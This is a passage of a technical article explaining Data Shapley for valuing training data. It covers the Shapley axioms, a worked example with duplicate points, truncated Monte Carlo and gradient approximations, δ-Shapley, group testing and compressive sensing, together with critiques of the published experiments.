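# Efficient variants of Data Shapley: approximations and extensions for valuing training data

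## What the Shapley value of a training point is and why it is costly

Data Shapley scores each example in a machine-learning training set by how much it contributes to the trained model's performance. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its participants. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) named the method in *Data Shapley*, which also circulated as *What is your data worth?* (2019). In the same year, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, applied the same formula for a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the formula would be used to divide the payment among the patients. Low scores can also help identify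 wrong labels, and high scores can suggest what kind of data to collect next.

### Training as a game

Supervised learning starts from a training set $D$ of $N$ examples, each an input paired with the correct output. A learning algorithm uses the training set to produce a model, and a performance metric scores that model on a validation set of examples held out of training. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of 1,000 patients, each with a medical history and a record of whether doctors diagnosed heart disease. The algorithm trains a small neural network on these records, and the metric is the network's accuracy on other patients. The problem is to determine how much each of the 1,000 patients' data contributes to that accuracy.

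The utility function $v(S)$ scores each subset $S$ of the training set by the validation accuracy, or negated validation loss, of a model trained on $S$ alone. Many papers write $U$ for $v$. The empty subset needs a convention, since there is nothing to train on. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, use the score of the best constant guess. Most formulas simply set $v(\emptyset)=0$. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that this is harmless because subtracting the same baseline from every utility doesn't change the differences between utilities, and the Shapley value depends only on those differences.

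A cooperative game is a set of players and a function that assigns a number to every subset of them, called a coalition. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) defines the data valuation game as one in which the players are training points and the payoff is the model's performance on held-out data. A player can also be a group of examples, such as all the records from one hospital. Treating training data this way is useful because it lets us apply seventy years of mathematics on cooperative games.

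The marginal contribution of point $i$ to a subset $S$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change in utility when $i$ joins. It depends heavily on $S$. For example, adding a photograph of a dog improves an image classifier a good deal if $S$ contains no other dog photographs, but hardly at all if it already contains thousands. The Shapley value therefore averages the marginal contribution over every subset that $i$ could join.

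### One formula in two forms

The subset form of the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of size $|S|$ among the other $N-1$ points. Dividing by it averages the marginal contributions within each size, and the factor $1/N$ then weights the $N$ possible sizes, from 0 to $N-1$, equally.

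The random-order form looks quite different:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $N!$ orders of the training points, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of points that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Jia, Dao and colleagues suggest picturing the data arriving one point at a time in random order. A point's value is then the average of what it adds to the points already there.

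The two forms agree because of a simple count. Take a subset $S$ of size $s$ that does not contain $i$. In how many orders do exactly the points of $S$ come before $i$? The points of $S$ can stand in $s!$ arrangements, and the $N-1-s$ points after $i$ in $(N-1-s)!$ arrangements. So the share of all orders in which $i$ joins exactly $S$ is

$$\frac{s!\,(N-1-s)!}{N!}=\frac{1}{N}\binom{N-1}{s}^{-1},$$

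which is the weight of $S$ in the subset form. Put less formally, a random order is equally likely to place $i$ first, last or anywhere between, so the size of the group ahead of it is uniform; and given that size, every group is equally likely.

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, so individual subsets can have very different weights. With 1,000 training points, the empty set has as much weight as all the subsets of size 500 combined. Semivalues are a broader family of values that allow other weightings.

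### Two duplicates and a third point

Suppose a training set has three points. Points $a$ and $b$ are duplicates, and $c$ is different. A model trained on $a$, $b$ or both scores 0.6, and a model trained on $c$ alone scores 0.2. Any subset that contains $c$ and at least one of the duplicates scores 0.8, and the empty set scores 0. The three points can be added in six orders, and the table lists how much each point adds to the score in each order.

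| Order of arrival | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| a, c, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The subset form gives the same result. Point $a$ adds 0.6 to the empty set, 0 to $\{b\}$, 0.6 to $\{c\}$ and 0 to $\{b,c\}$. Its average contributions to subsets of size zero, one and two are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the average of these is 0.3.

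Leave-one-out (LOO) is an older score that requires much less computation. It measures the loss in utility when one point is removed from the full training set, $v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$. Here LOO gives 0 to both $a$ and $b$, because each duplicates the other, and 0.2 to $c$. Discarding both duplicates because of their zero scores would reduce accuracy from 0.8 to 0.2. Each zero is correct for removing that point alone. But LOO fails under redundancy because it only measures removals from the full dataset, where a substitute is already present, so it cannot distinguish a useless point from a useful one that has a substitute.

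Near-copies have much the same effect as exact copies, and large datasets contain many of them. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, illustrate the effect of copying with a small two-dimensional dataset and a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training points. At first, only three training points had non-zero LOO values. When they copied every point once, all the LOO values became zero, while most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero.

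There is also some theoretical support for preferring the Shapley value to leave-one-out (LOO) scores. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2019) examines classifiers that predict from the $K$ nearest training points, and tests whether a score correctly predicts which of two points would help a random dataset more. Under a mild condition on the data, the Shapley value correctly orders every pair of points with different scores. LOO does so only for pairs among the $K$ nearest, because it gives every point farther away a score of zero. The paper also covers learning algorithms that react little to any single example, such as those with formal privacy guarantees. For these algorithms, the upper bounds on both scores shrink as the dataset grows, but the bound for LOO shrinks faster. This result is weaker support than the first because it compares only upper bounds, and the actual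 values may lie far below them.

### The four axioms

Why this average rather than some other? The usual answer is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions.

- Null player: if adding $i$ never changes the utility of any subset, then $\phi_i=0$. A point that makes no difference in any company earns nothing. A point that does harm on average gets a negative value.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every subset $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$. Exact duplicates must get the same value, whoever supplied them and whichever came first.
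- Linearity: the values for a combined utility $\alpha v+\beta w$ are $\alpha\phi_i(v)+\beta\phi_i(w)$. Validation accuracy is an average over validation points, so one can value the training data for each validation point separately and then average. This works for average loss as well, though not for a metric like the F1 score, which does not break up into a sum over validation points.
- Efficiency: the values of all the points add up to $v(D)$, or to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$ if the empty set has a non-zero score. Jia, Dao and colleagues call this group rationality. In a data market it means that the whole payment reaches the contributors, with nothing left over and nothing overdrawn.

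The word "efficiency" has nothing to do with computing time here.

The standard uniqueness proof starts with the simplest games, in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains a certain group $T$ and 0 otherwise. Points outside $T$ are null players and get 0. Points inside $T$ are interchangeable and get equal shares, and the efficiency axiom makes those shares sum to 1, so each is $1/|T|$. Every utility function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its values too. The duplicate example is 0.6 times the game for $\{a\}$, plus 0.6 times the game for $\{b\}$, minus 0.6 times the game for $\{a,b\}$, plus 0.2 times the game for $\{c\}$. Point $a$ therefore gets $0.6-0.6/2=0.3$, as before.

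Ghorbani and Zou originally listed only the first three conditions and concluded that any rule satisfying them must equal the Shapley sum up to an arbitrary constant. (The constant that turns the sum into an average is $1/N$; an appendix to the version titled *What is your data worth?* mistakenly gives $1/N!$.) LOO is a counterexample to this conclusion. It gives null players zero, treats interchangeable points alike and is linear in the utility, but it violates the efficiency axiom. In the duplicate example, the LOO values sum to 0.2, while the total to be shared is 0.8. Kwon and Zou later described all the rules that are possible without that axiom, which are the semivalues, including LOO. Shapley's 1953 list also had three conditions, but according to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the first is an efficiency condition that includes the null-player condition.

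Kwon and Zou argue that the efficiency axiom is not essential in machine learning, since multiplying all the values by a positive constant violates it without changing their order, and finding bad labels requires only the order. That seems right. The uniqueness theorem is a strong argument for using the Shapley value to split a payment but a fairly weak one for using it to clean a dataset, where other weightings deserve to be judged by their results.

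### A value belongs to its context

A training point's Shapley value depends on the learning algorithm, the metric and the validation set, as well as on the point itself. A patient's record may have a higher value for a logistic regression than for a neural network. Ghorbani and Zou note that a record's value should also change if the task, and with it the metric, shifts from predicting whether heart disease occurs to predicting the age at which it starts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the quality and representativeness of the validation set can change the values significantly.

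A point's value depends just as much on the rest of the training data. Removing $b$ from the duplicate example doubles the value of $a$ from 0.3 to 0.6, although $a$ itself has not changed. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled points to one corner of their small dataset, the total Shapley value of the original points fell by over 25%, because part of the total value went to the noise points. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies how one data owner's exact value changes as more owners join. A value computed today is therefore not a fixed price for the data. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly what the formula gives, partly because it leaves out considerations such as privacy.

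### The two costs

The first reason exact Shapley values take so much computation is the number of subsets. A set of $N$ points has $2^N$ subsets, and the utility of each one enters the formula with a non-zero weight. Without advance knowledge of $v$, an exact computation has to evaluate them all, because any omitted subset could change the answer. Three points need 8 evaluations, twenty need about a million, and fifty need about $1.1\times10^{15}$, which would take some 36 million years at one second each. LOO needs only $N+1$. A fast general method is unlikely because computing Shapley values is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that nobody expects to solve quickly. A particular utility function may still have enough structure for a quick exact formula, and nearest-neighbour classifiers are the best-known case.

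The second difficulty is the computation each evaluation requires. Data Shapley in its original form is retraining-based, meaning that each $v(S)$ comes from a new model trained on $S$. *Local Shapley* (2026) treats this training as the dominant part of an evaluation's computation. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, point out that the same formula needs only repeated runs of a trained model when it is used to explain a prediction by its input features. For training data, a model must be trained for every subset evaluated. After Ghorbani and Zou replaced the full sum with random sampling, Jia, Wu and colleagues could still value only about a thousand points in reasonable time with this method, even for models as simple as logistic regression and shallow neural networks.

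Deng and colleagues divide the remedies into those that need fewer evaluations, such as sampling, and those that make each evaluation faster, such as replacing the real model with a surrogate (a simpler model or formula). By their account, the first group still needs a number of training runs at least proportional to the size of the dataset, which rules it out for large models trained from scratch. The remaining option is to compute a different value, designed to need less computation. These approaches can overlap. For example, exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour surrogate are quick to compute, but they belong to a different game from the one defined by the neural network.

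These remedies need different tests. The test for an estimator of Data Shapley is fidelity, meaning how closely its values or their ranking agree with the exact ones. For a method that changes the target, the first question is whether the new target is sensible. Even perfect fidelity to a well-chosen target does not guarantee that the scores help in practice. In the duplicate example, the exact Shapley values rank $a$ and $b$ first. Someone who can keep only two points and takes the top two gets a model that scores 0.6, while $a$ and $c$ would have scored 0.8.

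## Sampling random orders and stopping early

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value by averaging a point's marginal contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all $N!$ of them. The method is much older than Data Shapley. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) traces it from Mann and Shapley's simulations of voting games to a version by Castro and colleagues that works for any game. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data, added a rule for cutting each order short, and called the result Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley (TMC-Shapley).

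### The algorithm

First train a model on the full dataset, record its score $v(D)$, choose a tolerance, and set every point's estimate to zero. Then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a random order of the $N$ points and start from the score of the empty set.
2. Take the next point in the order. If the latest score is within the tolerance of $v(D)$, credit the point with zero and train nothing.
3. Otherwise, train a new model from scratch on all the points so far, including the new one, and credit the point with the change in score.
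4. At the end of the order, update each point's running average with its new credit.

The loop ends when the averages settle. Suppose the full model scores 0.80, the tolerance is 0.01, and the scores in one order run 0.50 (for the empty set), 0.62, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.795. The first four points get credits of 0.12, −0.02, 0.11 and 0.085. The last score is within 0.01 of 0.80, so every later point in that order gets zero credit. Each model's score is used twice, as the "after" score for one point and the "before" score for the next, so a complete order takes $N$ trainings instead of $2N$.

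### How many orders are enough

Leave truncation aside for now, and fix one point $i$. Its marginal contributions in $T$ independent random orders are independent draws with mean exactly $\phi_i$. Suppose they all lie in an interval of length $r$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean, then gives

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2T\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

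To cover all $N$ points at once, add up their failure probabilities, which gives at most $2N\exp(-2T\varepsilon^2/r^2)$. The gains within one order depend on each other, but adding probabilities does not require independence, so the same orders can serve every point. Setting the total to at most $\delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

which is the requirement that Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) use in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*.

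For 1,000 points, an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05 and $r=1$, the logarithm is $\ln 40{,}000\approx10.6$ and the factor in front is 5,000, so $T$ is about 53,000 orders. Without truncation, each order takes 1,000 trainings, so the total is about 53 million trainings, or about 20 months at one second each.

Setting $r=1$ is generous, too. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, but a marginal contribution can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so $r$ is 2 unless we know that extra data never hurts. This quadruples the requirement to about 212,000 orders. In their paper on data markets, Jia and colleagues let $r$ stand for the range of the utility itself, and their formula has the extra factor of four. (It also has a factor of $N$, because they limit the combined error of all the values, measured as the length of the error vector, and not the largest single error.)

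An error of 0.01 is also large compared with the values being estimated. By the efficiency axiom, the 1,000 values sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted error. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 would require sampling 100 times as many orders.

Real contributions are usually small, but Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which they jump between the two ends of their range. For a single point whose contributions have a known variance $\sigma^2$, Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only $\sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ orders. With a standard deviation of 0.02, that is 80 orders, against about 18,000 from Hoeffding. But a guarantee for all 1,000 points together requires dividing $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises Chebyshev's requirement to 80,000 orders, more than Hoeffding's 53,000. Ghorbani and Zou use neither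 bound and sample until the averages stop changing much, which is practical but guarantees no particular accuracy. Group testing and regression estimators are designed instead to get more information from each trained model.

### What truncation saves and what it distorts

Ghorbani and Zou give two reasons for stopping early. First, the gain from one more point tends to shrink as the subset grows. Second, the validation set is finite, so $v(S)$ is an estimate of the model's performance, and measuring gains far smaller than its error is of little use. They set the tolerance by bootstrapping, which means resampling the validation set with replacement and measuring how much the same model's score varies. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 validation examples, the standard deviation of the score is about 1.3 percentage points.

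If a typical order reaches the tolerance after 250 of 1,000 points, truncation skips three quarters of the training runs. It saves an even larger share of the training time, because the skipped models are the ones with the most training data. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the first 250 models take about 6% of the time that all 1,000 would.

Stopping early biases the estimates. The gains in a complete order add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, and truncation changes this total by at most the tolerance. The estimates therefore satisfy the efficiency axiom up to the tolerance, and the bias averaged over all points is at most the tolerance divided by $N$. The bias for an individual point can be much larger. For example, a mislabelled point that arrives after the cut gets zero even if it would have lowered the score. The rule also depends only on the latest score, so a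 single model that scores close to $v(D)$ by chance can end an order too soon.

Points that matter mainly in large datasets are a harder problem for truncation. In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) measured how a point's average marginal contribution changes with subset size $k$. They found that it shrinks roughly as $c/k^{\alpha}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ differ from point to point and $\alpha$ is often between 1 and 1.5. For 1,000 film reviews and subsets of 100 to 1,000, this formula explained almost 99% of the variance in the average contributions. Under this formula, a point with $c=1$ and $\alpha=1.5$ contributes 0.032 in subsets of 10, while one with $c=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$ contributes 0.020. Their contributions are equal in subsets of 25, and in subsets of 100 the second point contributes twice as much as the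 first. Truncation leaves out the larger subsets, where the second point contributes more.

Ghorbani and Zou compared TMC-Shapley with exact values for logistic regression on synthetic datasets of only 4 to 14 points and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995. For synthetic datasets of 100 and 1,000 points, they had no exact values, so they compared truncated estimates with untruncated ones. Keeping only the first 25% of each order gave a rank correlation of around 0.8. They consider the bias from truncation negligible, which seems too generous. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.8 means that about a fifth of all pairs are in the wrong order. However, their test cut every order at the same place, whereas the actual rule continues until the score is close to the full model's.

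### Noise from training

So far $v(S)$ has been a fixed number for each subset. But training a neural network usually involves random initial parameters and a random order of examples, so training twice on the same subset gives two different scores. Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, trained a small image network 1,000 times on the same ten examples, with and without one extra point. The point's marginal contribution had a mean of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which is much larger than the Shapley values on the same task, often between 0.0001 and 0.001.

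If every training run uses fresh randomness, untruncated permutation sampling still gives the right values on average for the expected utility, but the noise means it needs more orders. If every draw had a standard deviation of 0.14, reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 20,000 orders. The real number should be lower, since Covert and colleagues found that the noise is usually largest in small subsets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) warns that values from retraining can change considerably from one computation to the next, and proposes In-Run Data Shapley, which values points within a single fixed run. Watson and colleagues keep retraining but fix the sequence in which each subset's examples appear, which makes the subset's score repeatable but the resulting values specific to those sequences.

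Sampling more orders does not correct a systematic error in the utility. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on a different application, proves that if the utility is wrong by up to some amount on every subset, the Shapley estimates can be wrong by up to twice that amount, on top of the sampling error.

### Gradient Shapley

Most of the computation in TMC-Shapley comes from starting each training run from scratch. Jia and colleagues point out that if a model can learn one example at a time, one pass through an order produces the model needed at each position. In the example above, 53,000 passes would replace the 53 million training runs.

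Ghorbani and Zou's second algorithm, Gradient Shapley or G-Shapley, applies this idea to models that learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. For each random order, it starts from random parameters $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step per point:

$$\theta_j=\theta_{j-1}-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\text{point }j;\theta_{j-1}).$$

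Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. After each step, the method scores the model on the validation set and credits the point with the change in score. As before, it averages these credits over orders. Since the model sees each example only once, Ghorbani and Zou search for the learning rate that makes the one-pass model perform best. In their experiments, this rate was larger than the rate for ordinary training.

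G-Shapley still has to score the model after every step, and it estimates a different quantity from the original Data Shapley. One pass over the data trains a model less well than many passes. The score also depends on the order of the earlier points as well as on which points they were, and each point gets its credit when it is the most recent example.

G-Shapley's agreement with TMC-Shapley varies a lot. On synthetic data with logistic regression, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.97. With a neural network, it was 0.7 to 0.8 for 100 points and 0.80 to 0.88 for 1,000. It was 0.86 and 0.77 on two sets of patient records, but only 0.62 and 0.57 on two image datasets with wrong labels. Even so, G-Shapley found those wrong labels about as well as TMC-Shapley did, and better than leave-one-out (LOO). Finding errors only requires the bad points to be near the bottom of the ranking, so it matters little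 if the two methods order the other points differently.

### The original experiments

The same paper supplied the founding evidence that Data Shapley is useful. To test whether it finds labelling errors, Ghorbani and Zou changed some labels on purpose and inspected the training points from the lowest value upwards. They did this in three settings:

- 3,000 emails with 600 wrong labels, and a naive Bayes spam filter;
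- 1,000 flower photographs with 100 wrong labels, and a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network;
- 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts with 100 wrong labels, and a small convolutional network.

In all three, Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections to find the errors. LOO did reasonably well with logistic regression but was close to random with the other two models.

In another test, Ghorbani and Zou added white noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish, and repeated the experiment ten times with different noisy images. The more noise they added, the further the average value of the noisy images fell relative to that of the clean ones.

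The experiments on patients are more interesting because nobody had corrupted the data. Ghorbani and Zou took 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database, for each of two tasks, predicting breast cancer and predicting skin cancer. Half of the patients in each set were later diagnosed with the cancer. Logistic regression on 285 features reached 68.7% accuracy for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, where guessing would give 50%. They computed the values using a second set of 1,000 patients and measured the results on a third, which guards against fitting the values to the test data. Removing the most valuable patients first made accuracy fall quickly, while removing the least valuable first improved it.

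Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to decide which patients to recruit. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict a patient's value from the features and diagnosis. They then applied it to 2,000 new candidates and added them to the training set, starting with the highest predicted value. Accuracy rose faster than when they added patients at random or by LOO score, and adding the lowest-ranked candidates first could reduce accuracy.

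Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 whole UK Biobank health centres for three cancer prediction tasks, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. They attribute this to age, which was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall but did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because the training set had only 3,180 patients, about 145 per centre, and a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a sample that small. The values also depended heavily on the model. The rank correlation between the centres' values under logistic regression and under a random forest averaged 0.52 over ten cancers. The correlation between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour model averaged 0.32 and was negative for one cancer.

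Finally, Ghorbani and Zou used the values to adapt training data to a different target. They collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions with an image search and valued them by how well a model trained on them classified 400 images from an expert collection. Dropping the pictures with negative values and weighting the rest in proportion to their values raised accuracy on other expert images from 29.6% to 37.8%. A similar procedure raised the accuracy of a gender classifier on a demographically balanced set of faces from 84.1% to 91.5%. Part of these gains may come from having 400 labelled target images to tune on, which the original models did not use.

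The evidence is strongest for finding bad data, though the patient experiments are a partial exception. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) found that choosing training subsets by Data Shapley works much worse on clean datasets than on noisy versions of them. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, likewise consider its demonstrated benefits limited to certain settings, such as datasets with added noise.

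### δ-Shapley and the case for small subsets

Truncation relies on the observation that adding a point to a large subset yields only a small gain. Watson and colleagues prove a version of this and use it to calculate how many samples each subset size needs. Let $\phi_i^k$ be the average marginal contribution of point $i$ to subsets of size $k$. The Shapley value is the unweighted average of $\phi_i^k$ over all sizes $k$, so we can estimate each $\phi_i^k$ separately.

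The proof depends on stability. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\gamma$ if removing any one training example changes the model's loss on any example by at most $\gamma$. This holds with $\gamma\le c/k$ for training sets of size $k$ if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and never too steep. Logistic regression with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, is the usual example. If the utility is negative validation loss, then no marginal contribution at size $k$ can be larger than $c/k$ in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples for that size:

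$$m_k\ge\frac{\gamma^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $\gamma$ in place of $r$, except that $N$ now counts subset sizes and the guarantee covers one training point. Since $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/k$, the requirement falls as $1/k^2$, and subsets of 100 need a hundredth as many samples as subsets of 10. (The bound should really be four times larger, because contributions between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ have a range of $2\gamma$. This does not affect the dependence on $k$.)

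Stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model from randomly chosen examples, does not satisfy this strict form of stability. Watson and colleagues use a weaker form that holds on average over training runs. Its bound also shrinks as $1/k$, but the number of samples required levels off at a minimum as $k$ grows. For neural networks, the theorem also requires step sizes that shrink during training. Their networks used an apparently constant learning rate of 0.01, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

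δ-Shapley, their proposed method, goes further and ignores most subset sizes altogether. It leaves out large subsets because the gains there are small, and very small ones because models trained on a handful of examples are mostly noise. For each sample, it picks a size at random from a band in between, draws a subset of that size, and trains with and without the point. The "middle" band runs from a third to two thirds of the dataset and the "low" band from 20% to 30%. The result is a semivalue and not the Shapley value, since it gives zero weight to every size outside the band.

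Watson and colleagues tested it on 100 training points from each of four datasets. The table compares it with ordinary permutation sampling.

| Dataset and model | Band | Permutation sampling | δ-Shapley | Speedup | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | middle | 1,021 s | 153 s | 6.7× | 0.87 |
| Adult, logistic regression | low | 1,021 s | 215 s | 4.7× | 0.85 |
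| Digits, logistic regression | middle | 817 s | 139 s | 5.9× | 0.98 |
| Digits, logistic regression | low | 817 s | 82 s | 9.9× | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | middle | 586 s | 263 s | 2.2× | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | low | 586 s | 108 s | 5.4× | 0.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | middle | 100,632 s | 60,474 s | 1.7× | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained network | low | 71,916 s | 18,152 s | 4.0× | 0.84 |

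The largest speedup, 9.9 times, was for a small logistic regression, and the neural network without pretraining gained much less. The baseline Watson and colleagues describe did not use truncation. Truncation already skips many of the models trained on the most data, so the speedup over TMC-Shapley could be considerably smaller. The rank correlations may somewhat understate the agreement, because the permutation estimates have sampling noise too.

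δ-Shapley extends truncation at the upper end of the size range but conflicts with it at the lower end. With 1,000 points, cutting each order at 25% keeps the subsets of up to about 250 points. The middle band uses subsets of about 333 to 667, so the two methods have no sizes in common. Suppose contributions fell exactly as $1/k$ in a dataset of 100 points. Subsets of 1 to 33 points would then account for 79% of a point's Shapley value (leaving out the empty set), subsets of 34 to 66 for 13%, and larger ones for 8%. Truncation would keep most of the value, and the middle band would discard most of it.

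The middle band probably ranks points so well because points that help more than others at one subset size usually do so at other sizes too. A good ranking is enough for finding bad data but less reassuring for fair compensation, which Watson and colleagues give as a reason for approximating the Shapley value. Beta Shapley also gives more weight to small subsets, but it is presented as a different value from the Shapley value.

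The sampling theorem does not require leaving out large subsets. If the number of samples falls as $1/k^2$ and training time grows in proportion to $k$, the total training time for subsets of size $k$ falls as $1/k$. For stable learners, occasionally sampling large subsets would therefore add fairly little computation and avoid the bias of treating every late gain as zero.

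## Getting more estimates from each trained model

Permutation sampling uses each trained model to value at most two of the $N$ training points. It needs a number of trainings proportional to $N^2\log N$ to keep the length of the vector of all $N$ errors below a fixed $\varepsilon$. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, attribute one factor of $N$ to using each model for so few points.

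### Group testing

Group testing finds defective items by testing them in pools. A negative result clears a whole pool, so a few well-designed pools can replace many single tests. Jia and colleagues applied this idea to data valuation by training models on random subsets and using each model's score to compare every point inside the subset with every point outside it.

The method uses a formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

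$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{N-2}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

To estimate all these differences from the same subsets, draw a size $k$ between 1 and $N-1$ with probability

$$q(k)=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{N-k}\right),\qquad Z=2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

and then draw a subset of that size uniformly. For a given pair, count the subset's score as positive if it contains $i$ but not $j$, as negative if it contains $j$ but not $i$, and as zero otherwise. The average of these numbers, multiplied by $Z$, estimates $\phi_i-\phi_j$. This works because each subset's probability is $1/Z$ times its weight in the formula.

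In the earlier example with duplicates $a$ and $b$ and a third point $c$, $Z$ is 3 and each of the six subsets of one or two points has probability 1/6. In the comparison of $a$ with $c$, the subsets $\{a\}$ and $\{a,b\}$ contribute 0.6 each, $\{c\}$ contributes −0.2 and $\{b,c\}$ contributes −0.8. Their sum is 0.2, and multiplying it by $Z/6$ gives 0.1, the difference between the Shapley values 0.3 and 0.2.

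To turn differences into values, the algorithm searches for $N$ numbers that sum to $v(D)$ and whose pairwise differences all lie within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt N)$ of the estimates. Jia and colleagues prove that a number of trainings proportional to $N(\log N)^2$ is enough for any bounded utility. Ignoring constants, this reduces the number of trainings by a factor of $N/\ln N$, or about 145 for 1,000 points. They note in their acknowledgements that this calculation was corrected from an earlier version. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, still list $\sqrt N(\log N)^2$, which is far too low.

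Wang and Jia tighten the bound by a factor of eight. They also simplify the algorithm by adding an imaginary player that never changes the score. This player's Shapley value is zero and adding it leaves the other values unchanged, so the difference between a point's value and the imaginary player's is the point's value itself. This halves the bound again and removes the search, which could have several solutions.

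They also show that the reuse is more limited than it looks, because a subset helps to compare two points only if it contains exactly one of them. This happens with probability $2/Z$, which is about 13% for $N = 1{,}000$ points and falls as $1/\log N$.

In practice, several studies found that group testing did not clearly outperform permutation sampling, and Wang and Jia saw no significant advantage for their improved version either. They explain that permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, which greatly reduces the variance when $N$ is small. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 points and most subsets score 0.3 above the empty set. Each useful subset then adds or subtracts $15\times0.3=4.5$ in an average whose true value is near 0.001. Reaching a standard error of 0.001 takes about 2.7 million trainings. If marginal contributions have a standard deviation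 of 0.02, permutation sampling needs 400 orders, or 400,000 trainings, for the same standard error. Group testing would need fewer trainings only above about 9,000 points, and that threshold would be higher if contributions shrink as the dataset grows.

Jia and colleagues reported that group testing was faster by several orders of magnitude on large datasets. They timed it on 900 photographs of dogs and fish and made larger datasets by adding copies of the same photographs. They checked agreement between the methods only on iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

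### Compressive sensing

Jia and colleagues also noticed that, among 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, most values lay close to the average and only a few stood out. Compressive sensing is a set of techniques for recovering such sparse signals from few measurements. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw $T$ random orders and compute every point's marginal contribution, as in permutation sampling.
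2. Combine the contributions into $M$ sums with random weights of $+1/\sqrt M$ or $-1/\sqrt M$, and average each sum over the orders.
3. Start from equal values of $v(D)/N$ and find the smallest deviations, in total absolute size, that reproduce the $M$ averages to within $\varepsilon$.

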